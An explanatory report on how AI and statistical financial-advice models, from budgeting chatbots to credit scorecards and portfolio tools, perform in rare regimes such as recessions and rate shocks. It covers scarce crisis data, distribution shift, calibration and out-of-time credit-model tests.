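# How AI financial advice behaves in recessions, market crashes and rate shocks

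## What the models do and why their data holds few crises

AI financial advice is guidance about money that comes from a statistical or machine-learning model, with or without a human adviser in between. Examples include a chatbot that draws up a budget from a user's bank records, software that estimates for a bank whether a loan applicant will repay, and software that picks a portfolio for an investor. These models learn from past data, and most of the recent past was calm. The United States spent only two months in recession between July 2009 and the middle of 2026. Developers therefore have few recessions, crashes or sudden rises in interest rates to train their models on, as do researchers who want to test them.

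### Three kinds of advice and the models behind them

Cash-flow advice covers household income and spending, including how much to save, which bills to cut and whether the account will last until payday. Older budgeting tools rely on forecasting models, which use past income and payments to predict those of the coming weeks. Newer ones use a general language model, which was first trained to predict the next word in a large amount of text and then trained further to answer questions usefully.

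OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) contains a worked example of the newer kind. Since May 2026, some paying US users have been able to link their bank accounts to ChatGPT. In the example, a user on a $110,000 salary wants to save a little more. The model sorts the spending from February to early May into categories, finds about $1,620 on dining and $1,250 on shopping, sets monthly caps of $450 and $300, and recommends an automatic transfer of $500 a month into savings. This advice is based on about three months of one person's spending and assumes that the salary continues. OpenAI also gave its default model a composite score of 79 out of 100 on personal finance tasks, which over 50 finance professionals helped to build and grade. The company published no breakdown by economic conditions, so outsiders cannot tell from the score how the model would advise someone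 in a recession.

In credit, the "advice" is usually a recommendation to a lender to approve an applicant, refuse one or charge a higher rate. The borrower sees only the decision. Upstart, a US company that runs an AI lending marketplace, says in its accounts that its platform takes in applications, verifies them and assesses their risk so that partner lenders can make the loans. One exception, where the advice would reach the borrower, is OpenAI's partnership with the financial software company Intuit. OpenAI wants ChatGPT users to be able to go from a credit card recommendation to their odds of approval and then to an application.

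The traditional credit model is a scorecard. It adds up points for facts in a credit file, such as missed payments or the share of a card limit in use, and the total corresponds to a probability of default. Most scorecards come from logistic regression, which treats the logarithm of the odds of default as a weighted sum of the inputs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of default, each x is a fact about the borrower, and the weights b are the values that best fit past borrowers. Machine-learning classifiers estimate the same probability with fewer assumptions about how it depends on those facts. A common type adds together hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it, so it can capture combinations of facts that a simple sum would miss. Both methods need a definition of default. *Analyzing the GSE Historical Data*, from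 FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit scores, defines it as a payment at least 90 days late within 24 months.

AI produces investment advice in two ways. In one, a forecasting model estimates the returns and risks of various assets, and an optimiser turns the estimates into portfolio weights. In the other, a person asks a chatbot what to buy or whether to sell. Chatbot advice is becoming more widely available. Bonifacic (2026), in *Now Claude can help with your finances too*, reported in November that Anthropic's chatbot Claude had gained its own personal finance feature.

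### Use and trust

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates investment advice, surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 on 24 July 2026. All of them owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, about four in five had used AI for help with investing, and 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio and 29% for social media influencers. Many misunderstood their legal position. General-purpose chatbots are unregulated in the UK, but 44% believed that regulation covers AI-generated financial information, and 32% expected compensation if AI advice went wrong. Most (73%) did know that AI can give wrong information.

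US figures look much lower. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* presents a Gallup study in which 18% of the Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had asked an AI tool. Three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so roughly one adult in seven had asked an AI tool. Only 3% had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise. Gallup surveyed 5,075 adults aged 21 and over between 20 March and 6 April 2026, according to Morga's *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026).

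Much of the gap between the two countries probably comes from who was surveyed. The FCA's respondents were young and already interested in investing, while Gallup's included retired people, and only 7% of baby boomers who sought guidance used AI. A survey by the consulting firm EY falls between the two. *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026) reports that 49% of more than 18,000 people in 23 countries had used AI to support a saving or investment decision within six months.

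Gallup found that 21% of US guidance-seekers it classed as financially stressed had used AI, compared with 15% of those it classed as financially fulfilled. The fulfilled group was also four times as likely to have worked with a professional adviser. If this pattern holds in a downturn, financially stressed people will rely on AI tools more than others do.

### Regimes, shifts and measures of performance

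A regime is a period in which the economy or a market follows roughly stable patterns. The US expansion from mid-2009 to February 2020 was one regime, and the two-month collapse that followed was another. A regime is rare if little or none of a model's training data comes from it.

When economic conditions change, the data a model receives in use begins to differ from the data it was trained on. Statisticians call this distribution shift, and an example can show its two forms. Suppose 90% of a lender's applicants have high incomes and default 2% of the time, while the other 10% have low incomes and default 8% of the time. The model has learned both rates correctly, and the overall default rate is 2.6%.

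Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of an outcome given those inputs, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, if low earners rise from 10% to 25% of applicants, the overall default rate rises from 2.6% to 3.5%. The model's average prediction also rises to 3.5%, because it still gives every applicant the right probability. Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes. If low earners remain 10% of applicants but layoffs double the default rates, to 4% for higher earners and 16% for low earners, the true overall rate rises to 5.2% while the model still predicts 2.6%. A recession can easily cause both kinds of shift.

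The example also shows why credit modellers measure discrimination and calibration separately. Discrimination is how well a model ranks risky borrowers above safe ones. The lender's model still does this correctly after the layoffs, because low earners remain four times as risky. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual rates, and the model's predictions are now too low by a factor of two. A lender that set its interest rates for a 2.6% default rate has therefore charged every borrower too little. Upstart's founders judge their business by the same two qualities in its *2025 Annual Report*, where they describe models that get better at "separating and calibrating risk".

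The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) statistic is a common measure of discrimination. The model ranks all borrowers from riskiest to safest, and at each point in the ranking, analysts compare the share of all eventual defaulters counted so far with the share of all good payers counted so far. The K-S statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. The choice of years affects the result. When FICO compared its newest score with its rival VantageScore's on mortgage data, the FICO score's advantage in K-S was about 5% without loans from the COVID years and over 6% with them.

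Calibration is the more fragile of the two, and the industry knows it. PYMNTS's *How Model Validation Helps Credit Scoring Evolve With The Times* explains that the default risk behind any given score changes with the economy. Whether ranking holds up in a downturn is more contested. *AI models could struggle to handle the market downturn*, an opinion piece by three bank risk managers, Sudjianto, Kosoff and Bridgers, warned during the crash of March 2020 that machine-learning models rely on correlations learned in good times, and that their ability to rank borrowers could "completely break" in a recession. In the invented example, this would happen if the layoffs fell mainly on high earners in one industry. The article did not test the claim.

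Investment models need other measures:

- The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of returns. A fund that returns 8% a year while cash pays 3%, with a volatility of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.
- Drawdown is the fall of a portfolio from its previous peak, and the maximum drawdown is the largest such fall. A portfolio that goes from $100,000 to $75,000 has a drawdown of 25%. A drawdown of 20% or more in the stock market makes a bear market, in the definition that Carlson (2022), in *How long bear markets typically last*, gives.
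- Market exposure, or beta, is how far a portfolio moves when the whole market moves by one percent. With a beta of 1.3, a market fall of 10% should cost the portfolio about 13%.
- Alpha is the return left over once exposure to the market and to investment styles, such as a preference for small companies, is accounted for. If the market beats cash by 10 points and a portfolio with a beta of 1.3 beats it by 15, then 13 points are exposure and, leaving styles aside, 2 are alpha.

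Returns from market exposure (beta) are easy to confuse with returns from skill (alpha) in calm years. A model that only takes on extra market exposure looks skilled while prices rise, and the difference becomes clear only when they fall.

### The rare regimes since 2000

A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, sets the accepted dates of US recessions. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, though strongly meeting one of these criteria can partly make up for weakness in another. The committee counted the 2020 collapse as a recession, even though it was brief, because it was so deep and widespread.

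The recession dates in the table come from NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions*, and the unemployment peaks come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The stock-market falls are for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The first two falls come from Kiplinger's *How Often Bear Markets Occur and 7 Other Facts About Them*, and the others come from the fund company Hartford Funds.

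| Rare regime | Recession, peak to trough | Unemployment peak | Stock-market fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 recession | March to November 2001 (8 months) | 6.3%, June 2003 | 49.1%, 2000–02 |
| 2007–09 financial crisis | December 2007 to June 2009 (18 months) | 10.0%, October 2009 | 56.8%, 2007–09 |
| 2020 pandemic | February to April 2020 (2 months) | 14.7%, April 2020 | 33.9%, 19 February to 23 March 2020 |
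| 2022 rate rises | no recession | none | 25.4%, 3 January to 12 October 2022 |

The four episodes have little in common beyond the falling market. Unemployment peaked 19 months after the 2001 recession had ended, but in 2020 it rose from 3.5% to 14.7% in two months. The market fell in 2022 without a recession, because of inflation and because the US central bank raised interest rates at what Voronoi calls a historic pace. Recovery times differed just as much. According to AARP, the US association for older people, stocks took 49 months to regain their previous peak after the crash that began in 2007, and five months after the 2020 crash.

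The number of these events in a model's training data depends on how far back the data goes. The next table assumes the data ends in November 2026. It follows NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, which counts a recession from the month after the peak through the month of the trough.

| Training window | First month | Rare regimes inside | Recession months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | December 2021 | 1 (2022) | 0 of 60 |
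| Ten years | December 2016 | 2 (2020, 2022) | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |
| Twenty years | December 2006 | 3 (2007–09, 2020, 2022) | 20 of 240 (8.3%) |

Even the longest window has a smaller share of recession months than the average since 1945. Over that period, recessions lasted 10.3 months on average and expansions 64.2, so the economy was in recession about 14% of the time. The counts could still change a little because the committee dates turning points months after they happen, and a recession that began in late 2026 would not yet be on its list.

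Credit models have to train on older data. If default means 90 days late within 24 months, a loan's outcome is not final until the loan is two years old, so the newest usable loans in November 2026 date from November 2024. Five years of loans then reach back to December 2019 and include the pandemic. The pandemic data helps less than it might, because that recession was the least typical of the three.

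### Two kinds of scarcity

A credit model may be built on data that includes no recession. According to VantageScore's 2022 timeline of credit scores, FICO 04, the version that the US mortgage agencies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac then still required, is based on data from 1995 to 2000. VantageScore competes with FICO and has an interest in making it look dated. But if the dates are right, all of that data comes from the expansion that ran from March 1991 to March 2001, and lenders kept using the score through the recessions of 2008 and 2020.

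Data on more borrowers does not make up for a lack of recessions. VantageScore assessed its version 4.0 on 45 million credit files over two years from 2016 to 2018, when there was no recession. For judging how the score behaves in a downturn, those files amount to a single observation of calm conditions. Data from only a few crises offers few independent lessons, however many people lived through each one. Newer inputs have the same limit. Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026) reports that the two scores the US housing regulator had added to its approved list by May 2026 use 24 months of a borrower's behaviour. For somebody who applies in late 2026, all 24 months are recession-free. Developers can at least test a finished score against an old crisis, as FICO did for its Score 10 with accounts from 2007 to 2009.

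A language model, by contrast, has been trained on a great deal of text about recessions, including newspaper reports from 2008, histories of 1929, textbooks, and posts by people who sold at the bottom and regretted it. It can define a bear market and list past ones with their dates. It may also have memorized how each one ended, which complicates testing it on them.

Having read about past crashes doesn't guarantee that a model will give good advice during a new one. Most text about crashes comes from people who know how the crash turned out, and it seldom records what an adviser told a particular household and how that household fared. Somebody who asked in late March 2020 whether to sell, with stocks down by a third in 33 days, needed advice that would be sound whether the recovery took five months or 49. The right answer also depended on the person's finances, since staying invested is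 sensible for someone with a secure job and a year's expenses in cash but could ruin someone who has just lost their income and owes rent. A new crisis will also fall after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, so the model has to recognise the crisis from what the user writes or from what it can look up.

Both problems arise when a chatbot uses data from linked accounts. The chatbot in OpenAI's savings example may have been trained on a good deal of text about 2008, but the account history it uses covers only about three ordinary months, in which the user's salary always arrived.

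## What statistics says about learning from a few crises

Developers usually fit a model by choosing the version with the smallest average error on the training data. If crises make up a share p of that data, the average has two parts:

average loss = (1 − p) × calm loss + p × crisis loss

Loss is the developer's chosen measure of error, such as the gap in percentage points between predicted and actual default rates. Suppose model A has a loss of 2 in calm periods and 20 in a crisis, while model B has 2.5 and 10. The table gives each model's average loss for four shares of crisis periods, two of which are the shares of recession months in the ten-year and twenty-year training windows above.

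| Crisis share p | Model A | Model B | Lower average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.18 | 2.575 | A |
| 1.7% (ten-year window) | 2.30 | 2.625 | A |
| 5% | 2.90 | 2.875 | B |
| 8.3% (twenty-year window) | 3.50 | 3.125 | B |

The models are the same in every row, and in a crisis A is always twice as bad as B. A developer with ten years of data would still choose A, because B has the lower average error only when crises make up more than 4.8% of the data. That choice is right if crises stay as rare as they were in those ten years and an error costs the same whenever it happens, but neither is likely in finance. About 14% of the months since 1945 have been in recession, and a lender that underestimates defaults in a recession takes its losses just when new money is hardest to raise.

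The same thing happens during training. When crises make up 1% of the data (p = 1%), an algorithm that minimises average loss will remove one point of loss in calm periods even if this increases crisis loss by as much as 99 points.

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, tested the extreme case, in which the training data contain no crisis. Xu simulated an economy with a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, a set of equations for how households, firms and the government respond to shocks and to one another. Xu then trained several statistical models on ordinary shocks and tested them on shocks five times as large. On ordinary shocks, their errors were between 0.004 and 0.08 on a normalised scale. On the large shocks, the error was 0.25 for a simple linear model and 3.8 for a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The linear model also beat the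 transformer in three more complicated economies, but its errors there were still large, at 0.6 to 2.0.

The equations of Xu's economy didn't change in this test, so the only shift was covariate shift. The lender in the earlier example could handle covariate shift because its model already had the right default rate for both income groups. But a model with no data near the new inputs has to extrapolate, and flexible models can do this very badly.

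### Many loans, one recession

A single recession produces many thousands of defaults, but the borrowers all faced the same layoffs and the same fall in house prices, so their outcomes are correlated. For n loans whose outcomes each have variance σ², with a correlation ρ between every pair, the variance of the average outcome is

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the loans were independent, it would be σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent loans that would give the same precision:

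effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.02, a correlation too weak to notice between any two borrowers, 10,000 loans provide about as much information as 50 independent loans. A million loans provide about the same amount, because the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ as the number of loans grows. If 5% of the 10,000 borrowers default, the standard error of that rate is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.2 if the loans were independent. A lender that saw 5% default in one recession therefore cannot rule out 10% in the next. Another 10,000 loans from a second, independent recession would double the effective sample size to about 100.

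This limit applies most directly to calibration. A shock that multiplies everybody's risk by the same factor doesn't change the ranking, as in the earlier lender example, so the lender can still learn a good deal from 10,000 loans about who was riskier in that recession. But the lender has seen only one recession, and whether the same people would be riskier in the next depends on how recessions differ.

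Market data have a similar problem when observations overlap. *Depth-Efficient Quantum Topological Data Analysis for Regime-Specific Detection of Financial Stress* (2026) tested a crash-warning signal on 190 windows of 500 trading days. Consecutive windows share 492 of their 500 days, so the sample contains only about four windows that do not overlap. In the 2020 shock, higher readings of the signal went with fewer crashes, the opposite of what a crash warning should show. Scarce independent data also limit how precisely a backtest can measure a Sharpe ratio.

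### Surviving three crises

A model that has already come through some crises seems safer than an untried one. How much safer depends on their number. If a model fails in any given crisis with probability q, its chance of surviving n independent crises is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the q for which that chance equals 5%:

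upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model gets through three crises without failing, the upper bound on its failure rate is 63%, so it could still fail in more than half of all crises. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 crises without a failure, or more than 360 years at the average pace of US recessions since 1945. The bound is only a worst case, because a model that never fails would have the same record.

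Three crises is a realistic number. *Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks* (2026) builds a macroeconomic and financial dataset for 1996 to 2023 and finds three major crises in it to test on. *Geometric Observables for Financial Regime Detection* (2026) uses a looser definition and counts 17 crises between 2000 and 2024, for which the bound would be 16%. However, it classes eight of the 17 as novel, with mechanisms that had no precedent. The formula assumes that the next crisis comes from the same population as the earlier ones, which is hard to defend if nearly half of them were new in kind. It also assumes that nobody tuned the model on the crises it survived.

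### Regime-switching models

Economists have a standard model of an economy that moves between good and bad times. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, explains it with growth in US output. In quarter t the economy is in a regime s, either expansion or recession, and growth y is the average for that regime plus random noise:

yₜ = m(sₜ) + εₜ

A transition matrix holds the probabilities of moving from one regime to the other. With values that match NBER's recession dates from 1947 to 2004, it looks like this:

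| | Expansion next quarter | Recession next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion now | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Recession now | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The expected length of a regime is one divided by the probability of leaving it, so an expansion lasts 20 quarters on average and a recession about four and a half. Growth averages 4.5% a year in expansion and −1.2% in recession, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points.

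Nobody observes the regime directly, so the model estimates the probability of each regime from growth in two steps. It first applies the matrix to last quarter's probabilities, then uses Bayes' rule to adjust them by how likely the new growth figure would be in each regime. Suppose the economy was certainly in expansion last quarter. The matrix gives a 5% chance of recession now. If growth comes in at −3%, that probability rises to 31%, and a second quarter at −3% raises it to 77%. A tool that based its advice on these probabilities would react only weakly to the first bad quarter.

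The recession estimates are the weak point. Hamilton notes that a regime's parameters can be estimated only from observations in that regime. For recessions, that meant 11 episodes since the war, covering about 50 quarters. Even if those quarters were independent, the standard error of average growth in recession would be 3.5/√50, or about 0.5 points, so the true figure could lie anywhere from −2.2% to −0.2%. The probability that a recession continues from one quarter to the next could lie between about 0.67 and 0.89, so its expected length could be anywhere from three to nine quarters.

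Those ranges also assume that the recession dates are known. Estimating from output data alone, without NBER's dates, changes average growth in expansions only from 4.5% to 4.62%, but raises average growth in recessions from −1.2% to −0.48%. The length of expansions is also uncertain, because the data contain only about one end of an expansion for each recession. The estimate is 20 quarters with NBER's dates, about 12 from output alone, and about 10 in statsmodels' *Markov switching autoregression models*, a worked example that estimates the original 1989 version of the model.

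All this concerns a model with five parameters. Hamilton thinks postwar data can support one or two recession parameters fairly well and warns of overfitting beyond that. A model with ten economic variables, each depending on last quarter's values of all ten, already needs 110 coefficients per regime.

The model also allows for only one kind of recession. After a collapse as steep as that of spring 2020, it would put the probability of recession at almost one and forecast growth of about zero for the following quarter, the same as in any mild recession.

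### Reweighting, worst-group training and extreme value theory

Statisticians have several ways to make better use of rare data. The simplest is reweighting, which counts each crisis observation more heavily during training. If recessions fill two of the 120 months in a ten-year window, a developer can give them 14% of the total weight by multiplying the loss in those two months by 8.4 and in every other month by about 0.87. This would be enough to make model B the winner in the opening example.

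Reweighting assumes that the old crisis observations describe the new crisis. It works well under covariate shift. For example, if low earners go from 10% of applicants to 25%, giving past low earners a weight of 2.5 produces the right overall default rate. It does not help with concept shift, because no weighting of past borrowers can show that their risk has doubled. In the ten-year window, all of the 14% would come from March and April 2020, so a model trained this way would be fitted to a pandemic rather than to other kinds of crisis. Reweighting is impossible if the data contain no crisis months.

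In worst-group training, the developer divides the data into groups, here calm and crisis, and minimises the highest group loss instead of the average loss. Whatever the value of p, the developer chooses Model B because its worst loss is 10 and Model A's is 20. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) shows that this is the same as preparing for the worst possible mixture of the groups. A mixture's average loss can never exceed the loss of its worst group, so the worst mixture consists of that group alone.

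The method needs correct group labels, and it has trouble with large neural networks. These can fit every training group almost perfectly, including the crisis group, and still do badly on new crisis data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* found that the gap between training and test performance is large without strong regularisation, which limits how closely the network can fit its training data. The method also assumes that outcomes are about equally noisy in every group, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, but market returns are much noisier in a crash. The crash group's loss then stays high whatever the model does, and training may keep fitting that group's noise, making the model worse on everything else. The next section covers whether training on a mixture of good and bad years helps credit models in practice.

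Extreme value theory deals with size. It starts from a mathematical result: for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold follow approximately one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. For a loss that has already passed the threshold, the probability that it exceeds it by more than z is

(1 + ξz/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. An analyst fits both to the losses beyond the threshold and can then estimate the chance of a loss larger than any in the data.

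The estimate is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose an investment loses more than 3% on one day in a hundred, and β is one percentage point. A daily loss above 10% should then happen about once in 80 years if ξ is 0.1, once in 17 years if ξ is 0.3, and once in eight years if ξ is 0.5. Ten years of trading give only about 25 days with losses above 3%, so the standard error of ξ is about 0.26, which is too large to distinguish these cases reliably. The calculation also assumes that extreme days are independent, although in reality they cluster, and that the tail keeps its shape over time.

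A related idea is to generate artificial crises. *Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, notes that historical data on financial extremes is scarce and often lacks diversity and severity. It describes generators adapted to heavy-tailed data, which could supply many more training examples. But a generator trained on past crises still learns from the same few events.

None of these methods adds a kind of crisis that is missing from the data. Reweighting makes some past observations count more than others, and worst-group training focuses on the worst mixture of them. Extreme value theory extrapolates beyond the data, but only for variables the analyst already measures. It can estimate the chance of a 10% fall in stocks, but that estimate doesn't show whether bonds would fall too or whether investors would lose their jobs.

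A lender whose data all come from years of low interest rates cannot learn from those data alone how borrowers will respond to a sharp rise in rates. They might cut their spending and keep up their payments, or they might default. The lender's data would be identical in either case, so any method that uses only those data must produce the same model, which would be wrong in at least one of the cases. Choosing between them requires information or assumptions from outside the data.

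### The Lucas critique

A crisis usually changes economic policy, and people respond to the change. The economist Robert Lucas objected to the forecasting models of the 1970s on these grounds in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He argued that the relationships in such models reflect decisions by households and firms, and that the best decisions depend on what people expect the government to do. If policy changes, the decisions change, and so do the fitted relationships.

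One of his examples concerns inflation. Suppose firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because at first they cannot tell a general rise in prices from stronger demand for their own product:

output − trend = b × (inflation − expected inflation)

If inflation averages 2%, for example, firms expect 2%, and output is higher in years when inflation happens to reach 4%. A statistician will find a stable link between inflation and output. If the central bank then raises inflation to 4% permanently, firms come to expect 4% and output returns to its trend. The link was accurate under the old policy, but it can't be used to predict the effect of the new one.

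Lucas conceded that short-term forecasts are only occasionally affected. He also noticed that forecasters rarely used the available data for 1929 to 1946, although extreme observations should in theory be especially informative. The forecasters apparently didn't believe that the same relationships held in the Depression.

Consumer lending has a similar problem. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), a gradient-boosted model, which combines many small decision trees, best predicted investors' returns on loans. The researchers warn that it captures only correlations. A borrower offered a different interest rate may behave in ways not found in the training data. Using a model can also change the population of borrowers. Stine (2006), in *Comment*, gives the example of a lender that finds drivers of white cars to be poor risks and stops lending to them. When it refits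 the model some years later, none of its customers drives a white car, so the data no longer show the risk.

Economists disagree about how much the critique matters in practice. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) simulated an economy in which people look ahead and the US central bank changes its behaviour by about as much as it had in recent decades. A simple model fitted only to past values remained remarkably stable. But *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models* (2009) found that policy changes also altered the size of the simple model's errors, and that the critique did matter once the researchers allowed for this.

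*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) restates the usual defence of fitted models, which is that people take a long time to notice a small change in policy, so the old relationships should hold for a while. This is reasonable for a quarter-point change in interest rates, but much weaker in a crisis, when policy changes are often large and widely publicised.

Xu's simulations suggest that a model's errors after a policy change depend mainly on how far the change moves the economy from the conditions in the training data. Models trained under one policy had errors of only about 0.16 to 0.28 when the change kept the economy close to familiar conditions. When the change created unfamiliar conditions, for instance through more generous unemployment benefits, errors ranged from about 3 to 19.

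### Hand's argument about complex models

Relationships in data also drift without any crisis. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand used this fact to question the value of complex models. He argued that simple models capture the large, obvious patterns, and that the extra accuracy of complex models comes from small details that are less likely to last.

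Hand's main evidence comes from 92,258 unsecured personal loans that a large UK bank made between 1993 and 1997. He fitted two models to every second customer among the first 5,000. One was linear discriminant analysis, which adds up weighted facts about a borrower much as a scorecard does, and the other was a decision tree. He then applied both to the other half of those 5,000 and to later customers, up to the 60,000th. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade around the 40,000th customer.

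The loans ran for 24 months, and a bank can't know who repaid until they end. By then it would have reached roughly its 40,000th customer. The bank would have started using the tree just as the tree's advantage was disappearing.

Gayler (2006), in *Comment*, wrote from experience in credit scoring that the oldest data behind a model are commonly three years old when a lender starts using it, and that the model then often stays in use for three years and sometimes for more than five. Gayler suggested fitting a linear model first and using a tree only for what the linear model leaves unexplained, so that most of the prediction comes from the linear model, which is more stable.

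Stine agreed that drift is serious, and described a hiring model that disappointed because the economy and the applicants had changed during the two years it took to collect the outcomes. But he wanted more evidence from real applications that complex models fail. He also noted that on one dataset in Hand's comparison, the best method had an error rate of 1.4% and the linear method 8.3%, a difference that could be worth a lot of money. Hand replied in *Rejoinder* that statisticians have powerful methods for handling drift but seldom build them into their classifiers.

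The loan test is suggestive, but it covers only one bank, one decision tree and one period, throughout which Britain was in recovery. Modern lenders combine hundreds of trees, which is more stable than using one. If ordinary drift could remove a tree's advantage in a few calm years, a recession might remove it faster. But the advantage might also survive a recession if the details the tree captures, such as combinations of high debt and unstable work, matter more in hard times.

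### Knowledge from outside the data

There are three main replies to all this pessimism, and each brings in information that a lender's or investor's own records lack.

Some of the structure of economic life is stable. A household that has $6,000 in savings and spends $1,500 a month more than it earns will run out of money in four months in any regime. Economic theory tries to extend this kind of reasoning to whole economies. Xu used the DSGE model to generate training data with large shocks and unfamiliar policies, then retrained the same networks on it, using the same amount of data as before. The transformer's error on large shocks fell from 3.8 to 1.5, and its error after a change in government spending policy fell from 2.9 to 0.3. Accuracy in normal conditions also fell.

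These are large gains, but the equations that generated the extra training data also generated the test. The result shows how much a correct theory of the economy would help, but no one has such a theory. Xu acknowledges that DSGE models are brittle when their assumptions are wrong. Even a simplified version of the true equations had an error of 0.80 on large shocks, about twice that of a small neural network trained on ordinary data.

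Another response is to use evidence from other countries. The United States has not recently had very high inflation, but Brazil and Israel have both had it, and Hamilton's survey cites studies of regime changes in both, as well as work on currency and government debt crises elsewhere. Other countries are probably the best source of evidence on crises that are new to a given country. But the largest crises hit many countries at once, so each additional country adds less information than an independent case would. If outcomes in 20 countries have a correlation of 0.5 during a global crisis, the effective sample size is about two. Countries also differ in their bankruptcy laws, mortgage contracts and unemployment benefits, so the same loss of income can lead to default in one country and not in another.

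The newest reply is that the argument about the two worlds does not apply in the same way to language models, because they have general knowledge from text, including accounts of past crises. But the evidence on numerical forecasting is discouraging. The 2025 Risk.net article *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters* describes a university study in which forecasting systems did just as well after researchers removed the language model. Alexander Denev of the forecasting firm Turnleaf Analytics found that general chatbots and specialised forecasting models made much larger errors than his firm's simpler inflation models. He argues that models trained on huge amounts of old data adapt slowly when conditions change.

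Those tests used older models, and predicting next month's inflation is a different task from advising a household. Good advice in a crisis may depend less on a forecast than on sound reasoning about what could go wrong. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* reports some sign of this even in GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which produced coherent reasoning about how a loan might turn out. The paper then used the model to predict how borrowers would have repaid at a different interest rate. Coherent reasoning can still be wrong, and these predictions are difficult to check because the borrowers never had the other rate.

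## Credit models tested on recessions they were not trained on

There are theoretical reasons to expect credit models to do worse in a recession, but they don't establish how much worse. Researchers measure that with an out-of-time test. They train a model only on loans from before a chosen date, use it to score later loans, and compare the scores with whether the borrowers repaid. A random split of the data can't replace this test, because if a researcher pools loans from 2004 to 2010 and sets aside a fifth at random for testing, the model will already have been trained on loans from the crisis.

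Most of these studies measure ranking by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Others use the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1, so an AUC of 0.80 is a Gini of 0.60. Both depend only on how the model orders borrowers by risk, so studies have to report calibration (how closely predicted default rates match actual ones) separately.

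A credit model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks borrowers by risk, can hold steady even when its predicted probabilities of default are well off. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on 134,804 loans from 2013 from LendingClub, a US online lender, and scored 293,057 of its loans from 2016. The best model had an AUC of 0.652 on 2013 loans it had not seen and 0.659 on the 2016 loans. But the default rate in the data had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the predicted probabilities were off by seven to eight percentage points on average.

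The researchers then added the same constant to every borrower's log-odds of default, choosing it so that the average prediction matched the 2016 default rate. This removed between 64% and 93% of the calibration error without changing how borrowers were ranked. The adjustment helps diagnose the error, but lenders could not have used it to correct their predictions in 2016 because it relies on that year's outcomes, which they did not yet have.

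There was no recession between 2013 and 2016, and the cause of the higher default rate is unclear. The dataset leaves out loans that were still running, which can make recent years look riskier than they were, because a loan that defaults early enters the dataset sooner than one repaid on schedule. The researchers also checked the sensitivity of their tests by adding artificial changes to the link between borrowers' data and default. Only the largest change, which altered 9.2% of the outcomes, produced a clear response, and only in one of the three kinds of model. The tests could therefore have missed a modest concept shift.

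### Default predictions from 2006 to 2013

In *Predicting Consumer Default*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2019) ran 32 successive out-of-time tests, starting before the financial crisis and ending well after it. They used quarterly credit files on a million US households from the credit bureau Experian. Their model averages the predictions of a neural network and a set of boosted trees. They trained it on one quarter and scored borrowers eight quarters later, then moved both dates forward a quarter for the next test. They defined default as being at least 90 days late on any debt within eight quarters, so the gap ensured that all training outcomes were known by the time of each forecast.

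The table gives six of the results for borrowers who were up to date with their payments when the model scored them.

| Quarter of scoring | Actual default rate | Predicted default rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2006 | 18.4% | 15.4% | 0.877 |
| Q3 2007 | 18.3% | 15.0% | 0.861 |
| Q1 2009 | 17.8% | 16.2% | 0.860 |
| Q1 2010 | 16.8% | 17.2% | 0.861 |
| Q2 2011 | 16.7% | 18.1% | 0.867 |
| Q4 2013 | 15.5% | 16.2% | 0.868 |

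The model's ranking of borrowers hardly changed, but the level of risk it predicted was too low going into the crisis (by 18% in the third quarter of 2007) and too high coming out of it. A two-year delay in the training data would produce this pattern. The model in use in that quarter had learned from borrowers whose outcomes ran to the autumn of 2007, just before the recession began. By 2011 the training data included outcomes from the crisis, so the model predicted similar outcomes for borrowers in a recovery.

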